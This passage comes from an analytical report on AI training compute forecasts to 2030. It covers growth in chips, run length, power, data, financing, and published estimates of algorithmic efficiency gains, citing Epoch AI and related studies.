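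The next models may settle the question. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, expects OpenAI to train Astra's successor on 400,000 processors. With the same chips, training time and utilisation as in the middle 16-bit case, that run would use $3.6 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. Growth of four times a year from GPT-3 would reach that level in early 2027. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 30 November 2026 that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's run will use $1.5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, a quarter of what he expected before the disclosure.

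## What produces the growth in compute and what limits it

A training run's compute is the number of chips multiplied by their speed, their utilisation and the length of the run, so its growth rate is the product of the growth rates of these four factors. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend line to three of them, using the ten largest models at release since 2018:

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of the growth |
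|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 times | 1.50 to 1.91 | 40% |
| Length of the run | 1.53 times | 1.37 to 1.71 | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41 times | 1.36 to 1.48 | 27% |
| All three, for models with complete data | 4.27 times | 3.58 to 4.93 | |
| Training compute itself | 4.17 times | 3.74 to 4.62 | |

The three separate rates multiply to only 3.6 because many models lack one of the figures, so each rate is estimated from a different set of models. Among models with all three figures, the product grew by a factor of 4.27 a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from the growth in compute. Epoch AI left out utilisation, which appears to have grown by a factor of about 1.1 a year, based on figures for only 22 models.

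Multiplying the growth in the number of chips by the growth in their speed gives the growth in the machine's performance, about 2.4 times a year. Epoch AI's data on the leading AI supercomputers show a similar rate, with performance growing 2.5 times a year since 2019. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 systems, also attributes most of the growth in training compute to larger machines. In Epoch AI's data, training used 10,000 chips for GPT-3 and 200,000 for Grok 4, a 20-fold increase, while compute grew about 1,600-fold. The remaining factor of 80 came from faster chips, longer training and better utilisation.

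Most of this growth has come from spending more. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a frontier training run rises 3.5 times a year while its compute rises fivefold, so a dollar buys about 1.43 times as much compute each year. That is close to the improvement in AI chips' performance per dollar, which has been 1.49 times a year since 2023. Measured in orders of magnitude, higher spending accounts for 78 percent of the growth in compute. If GPT-6 Astra cost $500 million to $1 billion, four more years of cost growth at the same rate would bring the cost of one run to between $75 billion and $150 billion.

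### Why runs can't keep getting longer

Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. It can start early and train for a long time, or wait for better chips and methods and train more briefly. If the run lasts L years, and chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, the result is proportional to

$$L\,e^{-gL}$$

A longer training run does more operations but has to start with older chips and methods. The best length, L, is 1/g years, where g is the combined continuous annual growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and hardware performance per dollar. Epoch AI assumes that better algorithms make the same compute go three times as far each year and that hardware performance per dollar grows 1.35 times a year. This makes g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40 and the best length 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's estimate. Its confidence interval is wide,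 at 6.1 to 14.2 months, mostly because the pace of algorithmic progress is so uncertain.

A training run can go somewhat past the nine-month optimum with little loss. By the same formula, a twelve-month run achieves 94 percent of the best result, an 18-month run 70 percent and a two-year run 46 percent. A developer planning a run much longer than nine months would therefore get a better model by starting later.

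Training times for the largest language models have grown 1.4 times a year since 2020. At that rate they would reach the best length around May 2027, with an uncertainty interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Growth in compute would then fall from 5 to 3.6 times a year if nothing else changed, or from 4.17 to 2.7 using the older figures in the table above. With the first, smaller drop, a run at the end of 2030 would be about 3.4 times smaller than if growth had continued at 5 times a year.

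Training runs may have stopped getting longer. If the trend had held, a flagship model released in September 2026 would have trained for about seven months, but Infobae gave a figure of 90 to 120 days for Astra. Epoch AI put the training run for GPT-4.5, released a year and a half earlier, at 90 to 165 days. Developers who release a new model every few months have a commercial reason to stop well short of nine months. They could still train for longer later, for a one-time gain of about a factor of two.

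If training runs stopped getting longer, a developer would have to add chips faster to compensate, by speeding up construction or by training across several sites.

### Chips and data centres

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but Epoch AI found the signs of this statistically insignificant, and they may only reflect a lull before sales of Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. The 2.5-fold rate is about what one would expect from budgets, since the largest cloud companies have increased capital spending by about 70 percent a year, and 1.7 times 1.49 is about 2.5.

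Manufacturing capacity also limits supply. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* identified two bottlenecks: high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit. It projected that the number of AI processors made would grow by 30 to 100 percent a year. With chips also getting 44 percent faster each year, total computing power would multiply by 1.9 to 2.9 annually. Supply has so far grown at a rate in the upper half of that range. Memory's share of the cost of AI chip components rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

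If the largest training run always used the same share of the world's chips for the same length of time, its compute would grow by a factor of 2.5 each year. Over four years, it would grow by a factor of 39, compared with 625 at the old rate of fivefold a year.

Chips also have to be housed in data centres, and one that draws a gigawatt, roughly the consumption of a million American homes, takes about two years to build. Even so, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3 times a year, according to Epoch AI's data. The largest site is now Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028, which would be growth of only 2.2 times a year from now. Because construction takes so long, most of the largest sites of 2028 should already be visible in satellite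 images. But Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers only an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute, so a larger site could be missing from it.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from September 2025, argues that construction times will slow investment. Investors don't know what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so they fund one step and see what the resulting products earn before deciding on the next. Each step takes longer than the last. Renting a few thousand chips involves almost no wait, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a data centre one to two years, and building a new chip factory four to five. The article's best guess is that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI's stock of compute, measured in dollars, was then growing about 2.2 times a year, which would have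 led to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, or 2035 with the delays.

The article acknowledges that companies can shorten lead times. xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days, and a developer can apply for permits before it has the money. The article's prediction also fit the first year's data poorly. By November 2026, OpenAI's compute spending was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Investors evidently funded the next step without waiting for the returns on the last one. They could become more cautious, and the argument would then apply fully.

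### Power, data and communication

The 2024 feasibility study estimated the power needed for a run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP, 5,000 times larger than that of Llama 3.1 405B, by scaling up from that model. Its 16,000 chips each needed about 1,700 watts, counting cooling and other equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts. Epoch AI expected chips to be four times as energy-efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts. If developers keep runs to three or four months, like Astra's, the same amount of compute needs about 12 gigawatts.

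Power is affordable even at this scale, as the study estimated that building and running the power stations would add about 40 percent to the cost of the chips by 2030. Time is the harder constraint because a new transmission line in the United States takes about ten years, and the wait to connect a power plant to the grid was about five years. A gas or solar plant can be ready in under two years, so developers in a hurry have reason to generate power on site.

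So far, power has grown faster than the study assumed. It assumed that US data centres would have 30 gigawatts for AI in 2030, that one company might hold a third of this, and that the company could put 80 percent of its share into one training run, giving 8 gigawatts. OpenAI alone went from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 a year after that, and its internal forecast for 2027 is in the low double digits. If it meets that forecast, it will have more than 8 gigawatts three years early, though it will need much of that to serve its users.

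The limit from training text is harder to estimate. The study put the indexed web at about 500 trillion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, the best ratio for a dense model, the rule C = 6ND becomes $C = 0.3D^2$, and one pass through the whole web supports a run of about $8 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP. Sparse models, such as mixtures of experts, need far more text per active parameter. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests 240 tokens for a very sparse model, in which case one pass supports only about $6 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. Repeating text up to about five times does little harm and raises the figure to $1.6 \times 10^{29}$, but much of the web is junk. Filtering for FineWeb, a public dataset, removed about 85 percent of the starting text, and a similar loss would lower that figure to around $4 \times 10^{27}$.

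A shortage of text would make pretraining less efficient before it made it impossible, because a developer can train a larger model on fewer tokens than would be ideal. The developer can also use images and video, which might triple the supply by the study's estimate, or synthetic data, which would roughly double the compute needed for a run. RL needs tasks with checkable answers more than it needs web text. The study's range for the training compute that data would allow, from $6 \times 10^{28}$ to $2 \times 10^{32}$ FLOP, is by far its widest, and the low end now looks more relevant than it did in 2024.

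Communication between chips sets a more distant limit. A model processes its layers in order and its batches of text one after another, and the chips have to exchange results at every step. As models grow, the number of sequential steps increases until the chips are idle most of the time. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that these delays become a problem at $2 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP and stop growth at $2 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP. Larger batches would raise both thresholds, if the model still learned as well from them.

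### Financing and the market falls of 2026

A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip, so the 6 gigawatts in the feasibility study would cost about $230 billion. The industry already spends more than that in a year. The Next Web (2026) reported that analysts' consensus forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

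The cloud companies may soon need outside financing to sustain this growth. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout from cash flow alone* cites an Epoch AI analysis of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, which found that their capital spending was growing about 70 percent a year and their operating cash flow 23 percent. On those trends, spending would exceed cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet had already raised $85 billion by selling shares.

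AI companies increasingly rely on borrowed money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion. The largest part is up to $34.5 billion that investors lend to a company created to buy racks of Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the loans. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guarantees $30 billion of the debt, most of it at 5.75 percent interest. Lenders without the guarantee get 8.5 percent and are repaid last. Because this much debt could be raised even though Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the expansion, Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute.

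AI shares fell sharply soon afterwards. 24/7 Wall St. reported that chip stocks lost a quarter of their value over October and November (*Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, December 2026). Reuters attributed tech stocks' worst day in a year to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending, and political resistance to data centres (*Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, November 2026). Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares, and they may lead lenders to value a supplier's guarantee less.

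The effect on compute would come late. Anthropic's lenders have already committed their money and will release about $24 billion of it by the summer of 2027. A gigawatt site takes two years to build, so projects that don't get funding this winter would mostly have opened in late 2028. The August conclusion still seems right for 2027, but for later years it depends on a lending market that is largely untested.

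### How a company divides its compute

Only a small part of an AI company's compute goes into final training runs. OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024. Epoch AI, using press reports of documents shown to investors, attributed about $5 billion of this to research and development and about $2 billion to inference. It estimated that the final runs for all the models OpenAI released between spring 2024 and spring 2025 cost about $500 million in total, most of it probably for GPT-4.5. The rest of the research and development money went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

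In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) checked whether OpenAI was unusual by comparing it with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their research compute spending when they went public. Final runs accounted for 22.6 percent of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, so the final runs' share of operations is probably somewhat higher than their share of spending.

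A developer could therefore make its largest run several times bigger without buying more chips. Raising that run's share of research compute from 10 to 40 percent would make it four times bigger, equal to a little under a year of growth at the old rate. This is why the article on lead times estimated that training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another one to two years even if investment slowed.

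Serving users competes with training for chips, and it earns money at once. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to produce them three- to fourfold. A company can also choose to train a model with far less compute than it has available. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had the equivalent of at least a million H100s. At 40 percent utilisation and 16-bit precision, these could perform $10^{26}$ FLOP in three days, and most of its 2026 models took less compute than that.

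### Outgrowing the world's supply

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year, and the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. A company can grow faster than the world's stock by taking a larger share of it, but that share can't exceed 100 percent. If the two companies start with 20 percent and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's triples, they will hold 40 percent after about two and a half years and 80 percent within five.

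The more recent chip sales imply a tighter limit. If the world's stock of chips grows only 2.5 times a year, the two companies would hold 80 percent of it after three years, at the end of 2028. Google, Meta and xAI also want chips, and the five developers together may already have held nearly half of the stock.

Once the leading companies hold most of the compute supply, their compute can grow only as fast as the supply does. For it to keep growing fourfold a year, the industry's capital spending would have to rise 2.7-fold a year, after allowing for cheaper chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of current annual world output. Epoch AI thinks growth like this would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up the economy dramatically.

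### The 2030 forecast against the evidence of 2026

The 2024 study combined its separate limits to forecast that a training run of about $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is as large a multiple of GPT-4's compute as GPT-4's was of GPT-2's. Six years of fourfold annual growth from the largest runs of 2024 would reach the same level.

| Limit | Estimated supply for one run in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
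|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | $10^{28}$ to $3 \times 10^{29}$ |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | $2 \times 10^{28}$ to $2 \times 10^{30}$ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | $10^{29}$ to $5 \times 10^{30}$ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | $6 \times 10^{28}$ to $2 \times 10^{32}$ |
| Communication delays | | $3 \times 10^{30}$ to $10^{32}$ |

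Chip supply is ahead of the forecast. A run on this scale needs almost 20 million H100-equivalents, and the study's estimate that one company could get about a fifth of the total implies a world supply of 100 million. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, roughly two thirds of them in that year. If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, the total will pass 100 million during 2027. For a single site to host the run, site capacity would have to grow 2.3 times a year, from Hyperion's 3.7 million in January 2028 to 20 million two years later. That is slower than the recent pace. A developer could also connect several smaller sites.

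Training runs are a little behind the trend of fourfold annual growth, which would have taken them from $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in mid-2024 to $1.6 \times 10^{27}$ by the end of 2026. The central estimate for Astra is $10^{27}$. From there, runs would have to grow by a factor of 3.4 a year to reach $2 \times 10^{29}$ by the end of 2030.

The study asked whether such a run would be possible but left open whether anyone would want to pay for it, which now looks like the more important question. In 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* still expected growth to continue through the decade and named investor sentiment, regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of research as the most credible reasons for a change. Developers' preference for smaller final runs is another credible reason.

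### Growth rates to 2030

Starting from $10^{27}$ FLOP in September 2026, different assumptions lead to very different runs at the end of 2030:

| Growth per year | Assumption | Largest run at the end of 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | The trend since 2020 continues, with longer runs and a rising share of the world's chips | $10^{30}$ |
| 3.6 times | Run length stops growing, but the leading companies still take a rising share | $2 \times 10^{29}$ |
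| 2.5 times | The largest run takes a fixed share of a supply that grows as chip sales do now | $5 \times 10^{28}$ |
| 1.5 times | Spending on the largest run stays flat, and only better chips add compute | $6 \times 10^{27}$ |
| None | Developers put all their new compute into experiments, smaller models and users | $10^{27}$ |

Growth of 5 times a year through 2030 is very unlikely, because it would require run length and market share to keep rising past their limits. For 2027 and 2028, growth of 2.5 to 3.6 times a year is plausible, since the sites are under construction and much of the money is committed. After that, a reasonable central guess is 2.5 times a year if AI revenue keeps pace with spending, and 1.5 if investors lose patience. Assuming a rate of 5 when the true rate is 2.5 would overestimate the compute of the largest training run in 2030 by a factor of about 20, and would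 make forecasts of transformative AI that depend on compute too early.

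## How better algorithms reduce the compute a model needs

While compute has grown, developers have also found ways to reach the same performance with fewer operations. If method A needs C FLOP to reach a given performance and method B needs C/k, the gain from switching to B is k. For example, a developer might have needed $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to reach a given pretraining loss with its 2024 methods but only $10^{24}$ with its 2026 methods. The gain is 9 over two years, so the annual rate is the square root of 9, or 3 times a year. At that rate, the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves every 7.6 months.

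The developer could also keep using $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and get a better model, one that would have taken $8.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP with the old methods. That holds only if the gain is still a factor of 9 at the higher level of compute. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) compares the extra compute that old methods need to match new ones with the compute that new methods save in matching old ones. These two measures of the gain differ if it changes with scale.

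Forecasters use the term "algorithmic progress" for better training data as well as better algorithms. They usually estimate it by working out how much improvement the growth in compute explains and attributing the rest to algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this method to the way economists measure productivity. With this method, anything else that raises scores, such as training on material that resembles the test, also counts as algorithmic progress.

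The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the chosen level of performance. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 image classifiers and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold in seven years. A harder target gives a much faster rate. In Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), the required compute halves every 7.7 months for 60 percent accuracy but every 0.67 months for 88 percent, which would be a reduction of about 250,000-fold a year. Early methods could hardly reach 88 percent with any amount of compute, so almost all the improvement looks algorithmic.

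### Pretraining from 2012 to 2023

The most widely used estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with a known size, number of training tokens and loss on standard test texts. They then took the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted to DeepMind's models and let each parameter and each token count for more as the years passed:

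$$L = \frac{A}{(N e^{nt})^{a}} + \frac{B}{(D e^{dt})^{b}}$$

Here t is the number of years since a base year, and n and d are the rates at which better methods multiply the effective number of parameters and tokens. The formula omits the floor E because the data were too noisy to estimate it. Training compute is proportional to N times D, so the two rates add, and the required compute halves every ln 2/(n + d) years.

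The researchers tried about 90 versions of the formula and tested how well each predicted models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed halves every 8.4 months (95 percent interval 4.5 to 14.3), which is a gain of 2.7 times a year (1.8 to 6.3). Forecasters often round the yearly gain to 3, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6. The trend implies a total gain of about 22,000 times from 2014 to 2023, though no comparison between models in the data shows a gain as large as 10,000. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same period.

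Updated data widened the interval to between 1.5 and 64 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Anson Ho, a lead author of the original study, wrote this 2026 survey of the evidence.

The interval also doesn't capture a possible bias from the formula's assumption that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that if developers with the best methods also train the largest models, the fit attributes to compute some of the gains from their methods, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. The estimate is too high if the best methods belong to developers with little compute. Ho accepts that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than his study found. Developers do seem to differ a lot. *Is there "Secret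 Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes 14 to 34 percent of the performance differences between language models to the company that made them, and only 3 to 10 percent to progress shared across the industry.

### An estimate from benchmark scores

Loss on Wikipedia text says little about reasoning or coding, and the 2024 study left out post-training. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. They assumed that a model's score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of its training compute F:

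$$\text{score} = s \ln F + b$$

The slope s measures how much the score improves with more compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed score falls by a factor of $e^{\Delta b/s}$.

To find the slope, the researchers needed models trained with the same method but different amounts of compute. They had enough data for only three families, Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average slope was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so algorithmic efficiency improved by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6, each year.

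The result depends heavily on those twelve models. The Llama 2 slope alone gives 4x a year and the Llama 3.1 slope alone gives 20x, because the method attributes more of the improvement to algorithms when compute appears to help less. Including the uncertainty within each family widens the range to 1x to 50x. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. The estimate of 6x is some evidence that progress has been faster than 2.7x a year since post-training became important, but it is also compatible with no difference.

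### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of the reported 22,000-fold improvement in methods. They used ablations, experiments that remove one component from a modern model and measure how much more compute the model then needs. They tested activation functions, position encodings, normalisation, learning-rate schedules and optimisers on small transformers. Most of these changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Combined with the switch to the transformer, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the individual gains. Adding published estimates for better data, better tokenisation and mixtures of experts still left the total below a factor of 100.

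Most of the missing gain appeared in experiments that compared transformers of different sizes with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that language modellers used before 2017. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The transformer's advantage widens because its loss falls more steeply as compute grows.

The algebra is short. Suppose the loss above the floor falls as $C^{-p}$ with the old method and as $C^{-q}$ with the new one, where q is larger than p. Setting the two losses equal shows that the gain grows as

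$$k(C) \propto C^{\,1 - p/q}$$

With parallel curves, p equals q and the gain is the same at every scale, which is what the 2024 formula assumes.

Extrapolated to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the gains are:

| Change | Gain at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP | Does the gain grow with compute? |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 | Yes |
| Growing training data as fast as model size | 3.7 | Yes |
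| All the other changes | 2.6 | No |
| Total | about 3,360 | |

The total gain is equivalent to algorithms becoming 2.1 times as efficient each year from 2012 to 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of the gain comes from the two changes whose benefit grows with compute. At $10^{16}$ FLOP, the total gain might be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would give in a decade.

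A single multiplier can't describe the gains for both small and large models. A university group that trains small models has gained much less from a decade of research than a company with a large cluster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* models an extreme case in which a better algorithm raises capability only if there is enough training compute to use it.

Because algorithmic gains can depend on scale, some measured algorithmic progress also comes from growth in compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues consider a series of models that all use the same modern methods, with compute growing 4.1 times a year. The series shows a gain over an LSTM that grows 63 percent a year, even though the methods don't change, while its gain over an ordinary transformer stays constant at a factor of 2. Those rates imply that the gain over LSTMs rises roughly as compute to the power 0.35, so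 each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 2.2. If compute stopped growing, this part of the progress would stop too.

The main weakness is the extrapolation. The LSTM experiments stopped below $10^{17}$ FLOP, about five orders of magnitude short of the scale in the table, and a small error in the slopes becomes large over that distance. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning transformers than LSTMs, so better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. But the direction of the effect seems reliable, because the advantage already grows within the tested range.

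Scale dependence explains the period up to 2023 better than the period since. Ho notes that capabilities recently improved without much growth in training compute, and Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models is evidence of the same pattern. Most of those improvements must have come from something other than larger training runs.

### Better data and distillation

Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better training data accounts for most of the measured gains in algorithmic efficiency, although he sees signs that new architectures, optimisers and RL have begun to contribute more.

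In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the gains from better training text with the gains from better training recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public recipe and a public collection of text. They trained small models on combinations of the two, using up to $10^{19}$ FLOP per model, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text gave a gain of 12.0, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one gave 3.7. The 2019 text consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 text comes from a far larger share of the web, filtered by a program that predicts which pages will improve a model.

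Making both changes together gave a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, compared with 44 times if the separate gains multiplied. As in the ablations, the improvements overlap, so multiplying separately measured gains overstates the total.

The relative contributions of better data and better training recipes may differ at the frontier. A small model has little capacity and benefits from carefully selected text, while a large one needs far more text and can learn from mediocre material. Many architectural changes are meant to keep very large runs stable or fit them into memory, so they don't show up as compute savings in a small experiment. The experiment also covered only public text, not synthetic data or paid work by human experts.

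Developers can also save compute through distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance with about 3 percent of its training compute. This reduction of more than 30-fold follows the usual practice of leaving out the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of performance, but doesn't by itself provide a way to train a model better than any that exists.

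*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay from February 2026, estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since the transformer total perhaps a factor of 10, or about 30 percent a year. It checks this against nanochat, a small open-source model that matches GPT-2 for $73 of computing time, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. This 600-fold saving is measured, but its breakdown is the essay's suggestion: a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from software tuned to the hardware and 8 from better data. Excluding cheaper hardware, the gain is about 100-fold over seven years, or a factor of 1.9 a year.

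### Catching up with the frontier

Frontier progress and catch-up are easy to confuse. Frontier progress is how much better the best model becomes when compute stays fixed. Measuring it exactly would require training a huge model with old methods, which nobody does. Catch-up is how fast the compute needed to match an existing model's performance falls. It is much easier to observe, and it is usually faster because followers can distil the leader's model and know that the goal is achievable.

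Diminishing returns also help followers. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares a developer on a fixed budget with a leader whose spending grows 3.6-fold each year. Both benefit from cheaper hardware and better algorithms. With the paper's figures, the gap in pretraining loss widens for about three years and then shrinks. This applies only when both developers' models learn to predict the same kind of text, so a leader with better reinforcement learning could stay ahead.

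The highest estimates of catch-up come from Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He took a series of score thresholds on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. At each threshold he listed the models that had reached it with less training compute than any model before them, and fitted a line to their compute over time. Some of the results were:

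| Score threshold | Models that set a record for low compute | Period | Fall in required compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | Mar 2023 to Apr 2024 | 70-fold |
| 20 | 8 | Mar 2023 to Jul 2025 | 8.6-fold |
| 25 | 7 | Jul 2024 to Jul 2025 | 210-fold |
| 30 | 5 | Dec 2024 to Sep 2025 | 17-fold |
| 40 | 6 | Jan 2025 to Sep 2025 | 17-fold |
| 45 | 6 | Feb 2025 to Sep 2025 | 30,000-fold |
| 50 | 2 | Aug 2025 to Sep 2025 | 2.1-fold |

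The median over all thresholds is 16 times a year. A weighted average, with weights that Scher chose by judgement, is 57.

One commenter objected that the result was largely due to Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. The commenter argued that their developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily reach the same scores with much less. When Scher repeated the calculation without the two models, the weighted average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The commenter withdrew the claim but noted that the average had still changed a lot for the removal of two models.

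A broader version of the objection still applies. xAI released Grok 3 about a week before Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed the same threshold with far less compute. Scher acknowledges that algorithms did not improve tenfold in that week. OpenAI's o1 would have come before both, but it isn't in the data because its compute is unknown. Ho gives a more extreme example, in which GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and about a fifth of the compute. If that rate held for a year, the gain would be a factor of $5^{12}$, or about 240 million.

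Short periods make this worse. The line for a score of 45 covers less than seven months, so a fall of about 300-fold in that time becomes an annual rate of 30,000-fold. The method also selects the model with the lowest compute estimate, so it tends to pick models whose compute was underestimated. An early version gave a rate of about 200-fold a year because the estimates for a couple of models were wrong. The line for a score of 20, which gives 8.6-fold a year, is probably the most reliable. It has the most models and one of the longest periods, and it starts with GPT-4, which was probably the first model to reach that score.

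The critic also argued that newer models have had more training aimed at benchmarks, and that reasoning models replace training compute with inference compute. Scher's own example illustrates the second point. Qwen3-30B-A3B beat Qwen2.5-72B seven and a half months later with about a tenth of the training compute, but it was more expensive to run because it produced many more tokens per answer.

Scher and the critic ended up fairly close. Scher's overall estimate was 20 times a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. He predicted that by September 2026 some model would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with 20 times less training compute, while the critic predicted about 13 times less. Both thought 3 times a year was too low for catch-up. Neither prediction is suitable for forecasting how capable the best models will be, because much of the saving depends on a better model already existing.

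### The rate in 2026

The main estimates differ mostly because they measure different things:

| Source | What it measures | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and text, small models | 1.6 | 1.5 to 1.7 |
| Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues | Known pretraining methods, extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 2.1 | |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining loss, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 |
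| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) | Price of running open-weight models, after removing cheaper hardware | 3.2 | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Benchmark scores of the most capable models | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI (Ho's own judgement) | All training, including post-training | 10 | 2 to 50 |
| Scher | Catch-up | 16 to 57 | |

Controlled experiments give the lowest estimates of algorithmic progress. These estimates are probably too low for frontier models because the experiments leave out post-training, proprietary data and anything that works only at large scale. Comparisons of released models include all of these, but they also include gains from distillation, training aimed at benchmarks and longer reasoning, so their estimates are probably too high.

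Ho's figure of a tenfold efficiency gain per year is less extreme than it looks. Early reasoning methods reduced compute needs roughly tenfold over two years, or by a factor of 3.2 a year. Multiplying that by the yearly factor of 2.7 for pretraining gives 8.5. But a tenfold yearly gain can't have held for long. Over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, it would have made methods about a million times more efficient, and Ho himself finds a difference that large hard to believe.

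For frontier models in 2025 and 2026, it seems most plausible that better algorithms cut the compute a model needs by a factor of 3 to 10 a year, at least for skills that developers can easily test and train. Over a four-year forecast, a factor of 10 a year gives a total gain more than 100 times as large as a factor of 3.

### What it costs to find a better algorithm

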